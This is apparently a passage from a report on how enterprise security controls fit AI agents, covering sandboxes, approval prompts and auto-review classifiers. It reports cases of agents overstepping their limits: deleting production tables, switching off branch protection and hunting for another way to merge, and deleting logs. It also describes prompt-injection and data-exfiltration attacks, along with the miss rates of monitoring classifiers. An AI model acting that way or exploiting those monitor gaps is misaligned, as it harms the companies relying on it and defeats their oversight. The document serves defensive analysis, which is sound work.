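An API gateway sits in front of a service's API, the interface that other programs use, and accepts or refuses each type of request. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that gateways and network rules both work at the wrong level of detail, because they can let an agent send email without checking who will receive it or what it contains. This slightly overgeneralizes, since some gateways can inspect the contents of a request. The company could use one to limit the agent to customer addresses on file, but that rule would still allow an email to Harlow, whose address is on file.

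Companies also keep systems separate so that a break-in at one doesn't spread. Okta gives the example of a company that keeps sales data in Salesforce and payroll in Workday. Someone who steals a sales login can't reach payroll, but an agent with access to both removes that protection.

Monitoring network traffic doesn't reliably identify agents either. Canale and Soulis (2026) explain in *Detecting Shadow AI* that network tools record a connection to a model provider but not the program that opened it. An approved application and a script written by an employee look the same if they contact the same provider.

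Restricting destinations still helps because it works regardless of what the model does. In the Copilot CLI test, a list of approved destinations would have kept the password file from reaching the attacker's server. It would help less against an attack like CamoLeak, which used GitHub's own infrastructure.

### Data loss prevention

Data loss prevention often looks for card numbers, confidentiality labels or other recognisable patterns, so it works well on data with a fixed form. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check at Uber that scans prompts for passwords and keys before the prompts reach a coding agent. Of the 212 items it flagged as credentials, 206 were real (97.2%), but this figure doesn't account for any credentials the check missed.

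Agents make pattern matching less useful because they summarise and rewrite what they read. The reply to Harlow contains no customer name, account number or attachment, so a filter has nothing to match.

Sending company data to an outside service is also no longer unusual. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) cites Cyberhaven monitoring that found 34.8% of the data employees submitted to AI tools was sensitive. It notes that ordinary work and deliberate theft now use the same interface and the same route out, so a company that closes the route to stop theft also blocks ordinary work.

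Data loss prevention can't catch harmful actions that don't send any data out, such as an agent deleting a database table or renewing a subscription. In TechNadu's *Enterprise Security was Built Around Data Loss*, Kaushik Shanadi of the security company Helmet Security contrasts data exposure with "action exposure", in which a system carries out operations nobody intended.

### Endpoint detection

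Endpoint detection works best when intruders behave differently from employees, and coding agents blur that difference.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of data from its customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the blocks that agents triggered were for accessing credentials and 28.8% were for running suspicious programs or commands. In one case, a browser automation skill decrypted saved browser data. Sophos thought this was almost certainly harmless but that the rule was right to block it. In another, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website and, when Sophos blocked it, tried a different tool. Switching methods like this used to help analysts tell a human intruder from a simple script.

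Sophos describes the data as a first pass and says the shift isn't large yet. Its percentages are shares of blocks, so they don't show how often an agent's work triggers one.

Endpoint tools can detect some of what agents do. Sophos' rules caught plenty of agent activity, and Elastic, another security vendor, reports that its endpoint software still records the results of an agent's commands. Chris Corde, SentinelOne's product chief, is therefore too broad when he says that traditional endpoint tools can't see agents that work inside agent platforms (Alspach, 2026). However, the alerts are hard to judge because the commands come from a trusted program but resemble an attack. Li and colleagues also explain that when an agent writes a file, endpoint software records the write but not the prompt that led to it.

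### How well tools recognise agents

Few published studies measure how well security tools distinguish an agent's activity from a user's. Canale and Soulis come closest, but they compare agents with ordinary programs rather than with people. They ran 12 simple test agents and nine harmless workloads on one Windows computer. Three of the nine were "behavioural twins", which ran an agent's script but connected to an ordinary online service instead of a model.

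| Detection method | Agents detected (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script-running program with an encrypted web connection that has started a shell | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Any program with such a connection that has started a shell | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Canale and Soulis' detector, which also identifies the online service | 12 | 0 | 100% |

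The two behavioural rules flagged all three twins because a twin behaves exactly like its agent. The rules also flagged a routine software installation. The researchers' detector did better because it checks whether the service at the other end of the connection provides a model.

The perfect score overstates the detector's reliability, because Canale and Soulis had used some of the test cases to correct it and counted an agent as detected if the detector found it in most of five runs. In a separate test with an agent that worked intermittently, the detector reported the agent in only 15 of 40 scans. Even when the detector finds an agent, it can't determine whether a particular action was appropriate.

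Uber's system, which Li and colleagues describe, also tries to judge the action. It collects the user's prompts, the agent's written reasoning and its tool calls, and uses language models to check whether the actions fit the request. In tests, it detected 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but it caught only one of the five attacks that abused permissions. In daily use, 49% of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts were false positives, many of them from long sessions with large codebases. The tests used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so a version with current models might do better. The company must also store what employees type to their agents, which Uber keeps for 13 months.

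False alarms take up a lot of analysts' time when there are many alerts. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), AI-related alerts to security teams rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks, so an analyst would have to examine about 17 alerts to find one genuine risk.

The reply to Harlow probably wouldn't trigger an alert, because the agent reads cases and sends email all day and this session would look like any other.

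### Audit logs

The company's logs would record that the agent read 12 cases and sent one email, but not that a sentence in the email came from the hospital group's case. Ordinarily, an investigator could ask the employee named in the log, but Omar doesn't know where the sentence came from.

Oswal and Cadeddu also object to ordinary logs because the party whose conduct is in question writes, stores and displays them. Such logs are fine for finding a bug but unconvincing in a dispute. The two propose signing each record and linking it to the previous one so that a customer can check the records without relying on the supplier. This adds complications. While building their system, for example, they found that a component meant to verify records had verified nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready.

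In a survey of 300 enterprise leaders by the security vendor Arkose Labs, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident (cited in Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). The survey measured confidence rather than ability, and Arkose benefits if companies feel unprepared.

OpenAI recommends combining records from several sources. Gateway records show what the agent tried to do, endpoint records show the state of the machine, and harness records can help explain the purpose of the action. With all three, Omar's company could probably work out what had happened and tell the hospital group, but only after Harlow had read the email.

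### The controls side by side

| Control | What it checks | What it assumes | What an agent changes | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access management | Whether an account may use a system or file | A trained employee decides how to use the access | A model decides, using the employee's access | The agent can't exceed the employee's permissions |
| Service accounts | Which program is making a request, and its permissions | The program's code fixes its requests | The model composes requests at run time | Separate permissions, and a way to suspend the agent alone |
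| Network rules and API gateways | Destinations and types of request | Permitted connections serve permitted purposes | One agent connects separate systems and chooses the details of each request | Blocks on unapproved destinations and request types |
| Data loss prevention | Content leaving the company | Sensitive data has a recognisable form | The agent rewrites data, or does harm without sending any | Detection of keys, card numbers and marked documents |
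| Endpoint detection | Programs, files and connections on a machine | Attacks look different from normal work | Harmless work can resemble an attack, and harmful work can look normal | Blocks on dangerous actions, whoever started them |
| Audit logs | Past actions and the accounts behind them | Someone can explain each action | The employee may not know why the agent acted | A partial history for investigators |

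### When every check passes

The customer confidentiality policy depends on both where information came from and who receives it. The case system records the source and the email system records the recipient, but none of the six controls compares the two. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't undo the agent's access to sensitive records. Approval didn't prevent the disclosure here either, because Omar saw only the finished draft.

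*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions of this kind, which a user requests and the tools permit, but which break a policy because of facts the model never receives. In one example, a user asks an agent to share a folder of introductory documents with a new engineer. One file has a harmless title but contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may read. In another example, closer to Omar's, an agent reads a document meant for partners and then a confidential quarterly report, and the user asks it to send a partner a summary of both.

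Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases that would break a policy and 60 safe ones, and gave them to five models. Each model committed the violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. These rates are high by design, because they removed every label that might have warned the model. An employee with only the same information might have done as badly, but employees often know more, such as that a colleague has left or that a report is still secret.

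The study also compared two automatic checks on the agents' actions. A filter that examined only content judged 68.8% of the sessions correctly, while approving everything would have been correct for about half. A check that also had the company's records of documents, recipients and policies judged 93.0% correctly. The filter was simple and written for the comparison, not a commercial product, and the other check had more complete records than most companies keep. Still, the difference suggests that adding information about the company would help more than refining the patterns a filter looks for.

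Agents also mishandle data in less contrived tests. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes tested agents on 12 realistic tasks, including customer support, with no attacker involved. Agents that completed a task often read information they didn't need or disclosed it to the wrong people. A company that measures only how many cases its support agent resolves could therefore count the reply to Harlow as a success.

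### The case that nothing is new

Some security professionals think the real problem is much older than agents. *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. TechRadar's *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones* similarly stresses security fundamentals. *The model may not be your biggest risk* (Lorica, 2026) blames recent failures on decisions about access and configuration. It argues that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a stronger model with tight restrictions.

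GitGuardian argues in the most detail that the problem is old, using the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's models reused stolen credentials there, as human attackers have done for years. GitGuardian recommends credentials that expire when a task ends, and networks that prevent one machine's credentials from working on production systems. These measures would help equally against a person and a model, and a company can adopt them without first solving any problem specific to agents. GitGuardian has as much commercial interest in this view as Oswal and Cadeddu have in calling the problem new.

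We can roughly test this view against the incidents and examples discussed so far. The table assumes the company had applied three familiar measures well: least privilege, segmentation (keeping systems and networks separate) and key rotation (replacing credentials regularly, or using ones that expire quickly).

| Failure | What the familiar measures would have done | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
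| Copilot CLI sends out a password file | Least privilege keeps production passwords away from the agent, and segmentation blocks the unknown server | Theft of data the task needs, through an approved site |
| Attackers use tokens stolen from Drift | Narrower permissions expose less data, and rotation shortens the theft | Theft while the tokens still work |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Segmentation and short-lived credentials limit the spread | The initial break-in through software flaws |
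| Coding agents delete tables in production databases | Least privilege removes the production credentials | Deletions in databases the agents need |
| An agent switches off branch protection | Least privilege removes the right to change the rules | Attempts to find another way to merge |
| An agent overwrites good code in its own project | Nothing, because the task requires permission to edit the project | The whole failure |
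| An invoice agent renews a subscription | Nothing, because the agent needs the payment system | The whole failure |
| A support agent tells Harlow about the merger | Least privilege could hide other customers' cases, but then the agent couldn't compare them | The whole failure, if the agent has to compare cases |

GitGuardian's side is right about the thefts and the most destructive incidents. Familiar measures would have prevented the failures in the first five rows or made them much smaller, without a better model. Least privilege is the most effective of these measures. Key rotation helps least against an attack that takes only seconds, like the one in the Copilot CLI test, because few companies replace their keys that quickly.

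But companies have little practice at applying least privilege to something whose needs can change with every request.

GitGuardian also recommends checking sequences of actions as well as individual ones. It notes that installing a package, querying a store of credentials and contacting an outside server can each look harmless, and that a monitor judging each separately would have missed the Hugging Face attack. Companies could detect such sequences before agents existed, but their existing permission checks are not enough to do it.

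In the last three rows, the agent misuses a permission that its task requires, so the company can't remove the permission without giving up the task. Employees can misuse necessary permissions too, but companies usually relied on employees' own judgement about what a permission was for. None of the three measures gives an agent that judgement.

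## How companies govern agents compared with the systems they connect to

Least privilege and key rotation can limit an agent only if the company knows the agent exists. Companies track ordinary business systems through a series of reviews, from before purchase until the system is switched off. An agent can connect to the same systems without going through most of those reviews.

### A payroll application and its agent

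Suppose a company buys a payroll application. The security team examines the supplier before the company signs the contract. The head of payroll becomes the application's owner, who decides who may use it and is accountable if something goes wrong. Every three months, managers review the accounts and remove access for people who no longer need it.

Suppose Ines, a payroll analyst, wants help finding mistakes in timesheets. She writes a few instructions for an agent, lets it use her login, and has it working the same morning.

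| Stage | Payroll application | Ines's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase review | The security team examines the supplier | Nobody examines it, because Ines didn't buy anything |
| Named owner | The head of payroll | Nobody, although Ines would probably be blamed |
| Access review | Managers check every account each quarter | Managers see only Ines's account, which Ines still needs |
| Change approval | Staff test and approve each new version | Ines edits the instructions, or the provider replaces the model, and nobody reviews the change |
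| Logging | The application records who opened or changed each salary | The application records Ines |
| Retirement | The company closes the accounts and archives the data | Ines stops using the agent, but its access may continue |

Every payroll control worked as designed. In the access review, a manager confirmed that Ines still works in payroll. That confirmation also renewed the agent's access, which the manager had never considered.

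Agents can also go unreviewed when a company has formally approved the product used to build them. The security team may review the product before the company buys it, but fifty employees can then build fifty agents with different instructions and connections, none of which the team has seen. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that companies make governance decisions implicitly when they first grant access, and cannot verify that the access stays appropriate as the agent's work changes.

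The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate the same problem with their hypothetical procurement agent. The company checks the agent's permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the requests.

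### Agents the security team can't see

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, asked IT and security professionals where they had found agents they didn't know about. The most common places were internal automation and scripts (51%) and language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plug-ins (47%), followed by online business software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows that developers had made themselves (40%). An employee can often create an agent in any of these places without buying software or asking an administrator for a new account, the steps that would usually prompt a review.

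An agent is even harder to detect when it uses an employee's login. A payroll application, for example, can't report an unknown agent if it receives only the employee's password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), in its comments to the US government, called this credential sharing the most pressing security threat affecting agents, ahead of any new technical exploit. Its members see employees in many industries share their own credentials with agents to give them direct access to company systems.

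Controls that start from a register of agents miss any agent that isn't on it. Suppose a company has 100 agents and its employees have registered 60. The security team could review those 60 and truthfully report that every registered agent passed, even though 40 agents were never reviewed. Those 40 may well be riskier, since an employee who takes the trouble to register an agent is probably also careful about what it can access.

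The six agencies therefore recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running. The comparison can also help a company estimate how many agents it is still missing. If the register lists 60 agents and a scan of the company's systems finds 50, 30 of which are registered, then the register covers 60% of the agents the scan found. If it covers the same share of all agents, the company has about 100, including 20 that neither the register nor the scan has found. The true number is probably higher, because registered agents tend to be easier to find.

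The agencies also advise companies to refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't on the register. This gives employees a reason to register their agents, because unregistered ones won't work. But this depends on whether systems can tell an agent from a person. Ines's agent would still get in, because it uses Ines's login, which is valid and belongs to a person.

### What the 2026 surveys asked

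Most figures on how companies govern agents come from surveys that security companies paid for or helped run. These companies sell products that find or control agents, so they benefit when the results look bad.

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey, one of the more detailed, drew 418 responses online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells agent security software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. The survey found that 82% of enterprises had discovered a previously unknown AI agent in the past year. According to the announcement's headline, 82% "have unknown AI agents in their environments", but the figure would also include a company that found an agent in March and registered it in April.

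The Alliance also found that 68% of organisations were confident they could see their agents, which it considers at odds with the 82%. At least half of respondents must be in both groups. But a company that monitors its systems well should find more unknown agents than one that never looks, so some of that confidence may be justified.

Other surveys on related questions produced very different results. Dataconomy describes one by Cybersecurity Insiders and the identity company Saviynt. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers chief information security officers and other security executives. Osterman Research conducted *The State of AI 2026* (2026) for AvePoint, which sells data governance software.

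| Company behind the survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saviynt | 235 security leaders | They lacked full visibility into their AI identities | 92% |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | They had discovered an unknown agent in the past year | 82% |
| Okta | Over 300 security executives | They couldn't confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they were authorised to do | Over 50% |
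| AvePoint | 750 leaders in data management, security or AI | They couldn't account for unsanctioned agent activity | 21.1% |

Much of this spread probably comes from how the questions were worded. Few respondents would claim "full" visibility, and those in the 21.1% had to admit to a serious failing. The word "agent" is also unclear. In another survey, with the identity company Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance asked organisations how many agents they had and concluded that the answers reflected confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent.

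The 418 respondents in the Token Security survey were security professionals who chose to answer an online survey about agents, so they are unlikely to be a random sample of companies. The uncertainty in the 82% figure is therefore larger than the margin of about four percentage points that a random sample would have, and it can't be calculated. It is still reasonable to conclude that many companies have agents they don't know about, since even the lowest of these figures is about one in five, but the surveys can't establish whether the share is a quarter or nearly all.

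### Who owns an agent

The best figures on ownership come from a different Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Its sponsor was Aembit, which sells software for managing the identities of programs and agents. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports how respondents assigned responsibility when an agent does something unintended:

| Who is responsible | Share of organisations |
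|---|---|
| Security or IT | 28% |
| Development or engineering | 25% |
| Business or product owners | 18% |
| Unsure | 15% |

Different companies can sensibly choose different departments as owners. The 15% who were unsure are more worrying, because nobody at those companies would know who should act after an incident. Aembit also reports that only 9% make their identity team responsible for agents' access, although that team usually manages access for everyone else.

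Organisations also mix several ways of identifying agents. In the same survey, which allowed more than one answer, 36% gave an agent a dedicated identity, 43% used a shared or generic account, and 31% let agents work under a person's identity. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. An access review can't catch an agent's excess permissions if the agent is listed as an employee.

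In the survey, 57% of respondents had moderate or high confidence that their agents had appropriate access, but 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, so at least 31% gave both answers. Perhaps they regard some excess access as normal, as companies long have with employees. People also tend to agree with survey statements, which may have raised the 74%.

Few companies seem to have controls that automatically stop an agent from exceeding its scope. In the Token Security survey, 38% of respondents require a person to approve an out-of-scope action, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically. A log entry may help an investigator later, but it doesn't prevent the action. Only 21% report a formal process for decommissioning agents. At most of the other companies, an agent's access presumably ends when a token expires or somebody remembers to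 remove it.

Saviynt's survey came closest to comparing agents with the systems they connect to. In 71% of organisations, AI tools could access core business systems such as Salesforce and SAP, but only 16% said they governed that access effectively. Both figures cover all AI tools, not only agents, and respondents decided for themselves what "effectively" meant.

### The six agencies' guidance

On 1 May 2026, the six cyber agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the six, listed limiting agents' autonomy, layering defences and monitoring continuously among the main recommendations. The full document sorts the risks into five categories:

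- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker steals or imitates its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** a system checks an agent's permission once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the answer after circumstances change.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, such as disabling security updates because they would require a server to restart.
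- **Structure:** an error or a compromise spreads between connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can work out which one caused it.

One incident can involve several of these categories. In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives an agent broad write access so it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks whether that employee may order it.

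The agencies advise companies never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Companies should grant access for a specific job and a limited time, and check it again at each request. They should start with small deployments and extend an agent's access only as they learn how it behaves. Their policies should also name who owns the risk, which would fill the gap in the second row of Ines's table. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, or whether the company could drop the task.

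Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, repeated much of this in August, calling for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

Many companies had already gone further than the guidance allows. In the Aembit survey, 50% of organisations used agents to generate code and 41% used them for infrastructure and IT operations. Some of that work may be low-risk, but changing production servers is not. A company that followed the guidance literally would have to withdraw agents that can do this or greatly reduce their access, even those its engineers depend on. The agencies accept that loss because they want companies to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

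### The American request for information

In January 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The centre invited comments until 9 March on agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, but not on ordinary chatbots. It asked about attacks through the data a model reads or learns from, backdoors hidden in models, and harmful behaviour by models that nobody has tampered with. It also asked how widely companies had adopted existing security guidelines and where those guidelines might not suit agents.

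The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counted over 80 substantive comments. The most common position, which Amazon and Microsoft shared, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a separate one for agents. Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance, and one of them, ACT, warned that rules written for the largest companies could shut out small developers. Many of the commenters sell agents or would bear the cost of binding rules, so their preference for voluntary ones isn't surprising.

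Anthropic and Microsoft argued that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. A company's response usually begins when somebody decides that an incident has occurred. If the definition requires an intruder, the branch-protection case in Pluto's data might never reach the security team.

In their official summary, published in May, Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. We can't infer from these responses what companies in general think, since only those with a strong interest tend to answer requests for comment.

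### What companies are obliged to do

None of these documents creates a legal duty. The six agencies make recommendations, and they state in a disclaimer that the material is general and not legal advice. The request for information contained only questions, and NIST (2026) said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines.

NIST is also adapting its main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, for different kinds of AI. US federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their systems, so a version for agents could be influential. But when NIST updated the project's page on 20 October 2026, its versions for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offers only one outline, which covers predictive AI. (The title says "super intelligence" because a September executive order requires US agencies to use that term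 in place of "artificial intelligence".) NIST has also been publishing blog posts on agents' identities, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

The most relevant new US guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. This partly addresses the problem Anthropic and Microsoft described, because a company that adopted the definition could treat an agent switching off branch protection as an incident even though the agent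 had permission.

Companies have binding duties that apply to agents indirectly. A contractor whose government contract includes NIST's rules for sensitive information must apply least privilege to its agents as well as its staff. European data protection law requires a company to secure employees' salary records whether an employee or an employee's agent opens them. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring also points to US procurement requirements, the EU AI Act and China's policy on agents, and expects compliance demands to grow.

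Kurtz and Krawiecka explain that the EU AI Act, which is binding law, classifies AI systems by risk and imposes stricter duties on riskier ones. The classification depends largely on what a system is for rather than what it can access. Screening job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk. A coding agent with a shell and production passwords could fall outside the strictest category while posing a greater security risk than many systems inside it.

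### When the approved route is too slow

Strict rules can make the problem worse if employees respond by using agents in secret. In the Aembit survey, 43% of organisations said that setting up authentication and credentials for a typical agent takes one to ten days of engineering work, whereas Ines can paste in a password in under a minute. If the approved route also requires a form and committee approval, some employees will avoid it, and the security team will know less about the agents they use than under looser rules.

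CNAS (2026), a US think tank, warned in comments to NIST that without mature frameworks for trusting agents, adoption will either stall through excessive caution or go ahead unchecked. Both can happen in the same company, when the official programme waits for approval and employees carry on without it. This argument is plausible but rests on experience rather than measurement. The surveys count unknown agents but don't show how many of their creators were avoiding a rule and how many didn't know it existed. If most didn't know, loosening the rules would achieve little, and telling employees about them would help more.

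A company can reduce the temptation to skip review by matching the review to the risk. An agent that only reads public documents could get approval within minutes, while one that changes salaries would go through the same stages as the payroll application. This fits the six agencies' advice to start small and extend access gradually. But Ines's agent reads confidential pay records, so it would need the slower review, and she would still have the same reason to skip it.

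## Sandboxes, approval prompts and reversible changes

Limits built into an agent's harness apply even if the security team doesn't know the agent exists, so the harness may still restrict Ines's agent, which nobody at the company reviewed. The usual limits are sandboxes and approval prompts. A newer approach lets a command run but holds back its changes until the user has seen them.

### What a sandbox restricts

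Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) explains that the operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox on every command the agent runs and any program that command starts. If `cargo build` runs a script hidden in a library, the script is under the same limits as the build.

The sandbox lets these programs change files only in the project folder. It also blocks their direct access to the internet. Their traffic has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved domains and prompts the user about new ones.

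Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits need each other:

| | Network limited | Network open |
|---|---|---|
| **Files limited** | Programs can use the project and approved sites | Programs can send the project's contents anywhere |
| **Files open** | Programs can read every secret, and can alter system files to get around the network limit | Programs can read any secret and send it anywhere |

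To protect secrets, Claude Code's sandbox relies heavily on limiting network access. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, sandboxed commands could by default read files anywhere on the computer except in certain denied folders. This is convenient because programs load libraries and settings from all over the disk, but it means that the list of approved domains may be the only thing protecting a saved key.

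That list can fail even when the proxy enforces it correctly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a flaw that outsiders reported in its office agent, Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy allowed that domain. But the same domain also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account, so a malicious file could lead the agent to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by making the proxy accept only requests that carry the session's own token. It now treats approving a domain as allowing everything a program can do there.

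Sandboxes are most valuable when nothing in a harmful request would lead the model to refuse it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a check that compares actions with the user's request would have found no mismatch. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented this.

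### Too tight and too loose

A tight sandbox stops some legitimate programs from working. Docker, which runs software in containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Zhong and colleagues also found reports of sandboxes blocking access to graphics processors. Developers can make exceptions, but some undo the protection. Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed programs reach Docker's control channel effectively gives them access to the whole machine.

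Harnesses therefore provide ways to run commands outside the sandbox. In May, Claude Code could ask to rerun a failed command unsandboxed. If the sandbox couldn't start, perhaps because a component was missing, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it. Administrators could change both settings, but a company that had only told its developers to turn on the sandbox might have had some machines running without one.

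A loose sandbox leaves more for the agent to damage or leak, but even a well-designed one has to include the project's source code, which may contain unsaved work and a file of keys. Suppliers have added some protection inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026 version) says that Codex's default sandbox makes the project's Git history read-only, so a command run inside it can't delete earlier versions along with the code. Cowork lets users share a folder in a mode that permits changes but not deletion, although an agent could still overwrite a document with an empty one.

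Codex's cloud service sets up the project with internet access and any secrets the setup requires, then removes the secrets before the agent starts. The agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. This arrangement works well if the setup can fetch everything the agent needs, but less well if the agent turns out to need another library halfway through.

Stronger isolation can also weaken a company's other controls. Anthropic's Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. When corporate security teams asked why their endpoint detection software couldn't monitor activity inside it, Anthropic explained that the barrier containing Claude also kept their software out. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

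### Approving by habit

An approval prompt protects a user who understands the request and is still paying attention. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session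 and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers are at work. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic was about to promote a replacement for these prompts.

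Users scrutinise plans more closely, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, whereas a shell command may be hard to interpret. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, one command that Codex wrote for a simple file operation was 330 characters long. The comparison isn't exact, because people also reject plans over matters of taste, such as how to organise the code.

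Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had permanently allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it writes. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

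A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts, because commands that stay inside it don't each need one. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Letting another model decide

Anthropic and OpenAI now let users hand most approval requests to a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, reads and edits inside the project generally go ahead without review. A classifier, a model that only allows or blocks actions, checks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, so instructions planted there can't influence it directly.

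Anthropic has published several tests of the classifier:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, March | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, March | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, March | Missed 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of testers, August | Missed 11% |
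| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, August | Missed 7% after improvements, down from 12% |

In the study of testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Both missed the other 110, about a tenth of the total, so having a person check everything auto mode allowed would have helped very little.

In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The difficulty of determining what a request authorises also makes least privilege hard to apply to agents.

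Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an independent stress test of 128 scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of these actions changed systems through edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. Much of the difference is probably because these scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, whereas the commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous. Neither figure is a miss rate for ordinary work, but the 81% figure is relevant to a company whose settings files control live servers.

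In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate was only 0.09% when the latest Claude models ran without it, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds. The test replaced both companies' browser tools with a common one, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

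Auto-review checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex then found a safer method in four of the seven refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

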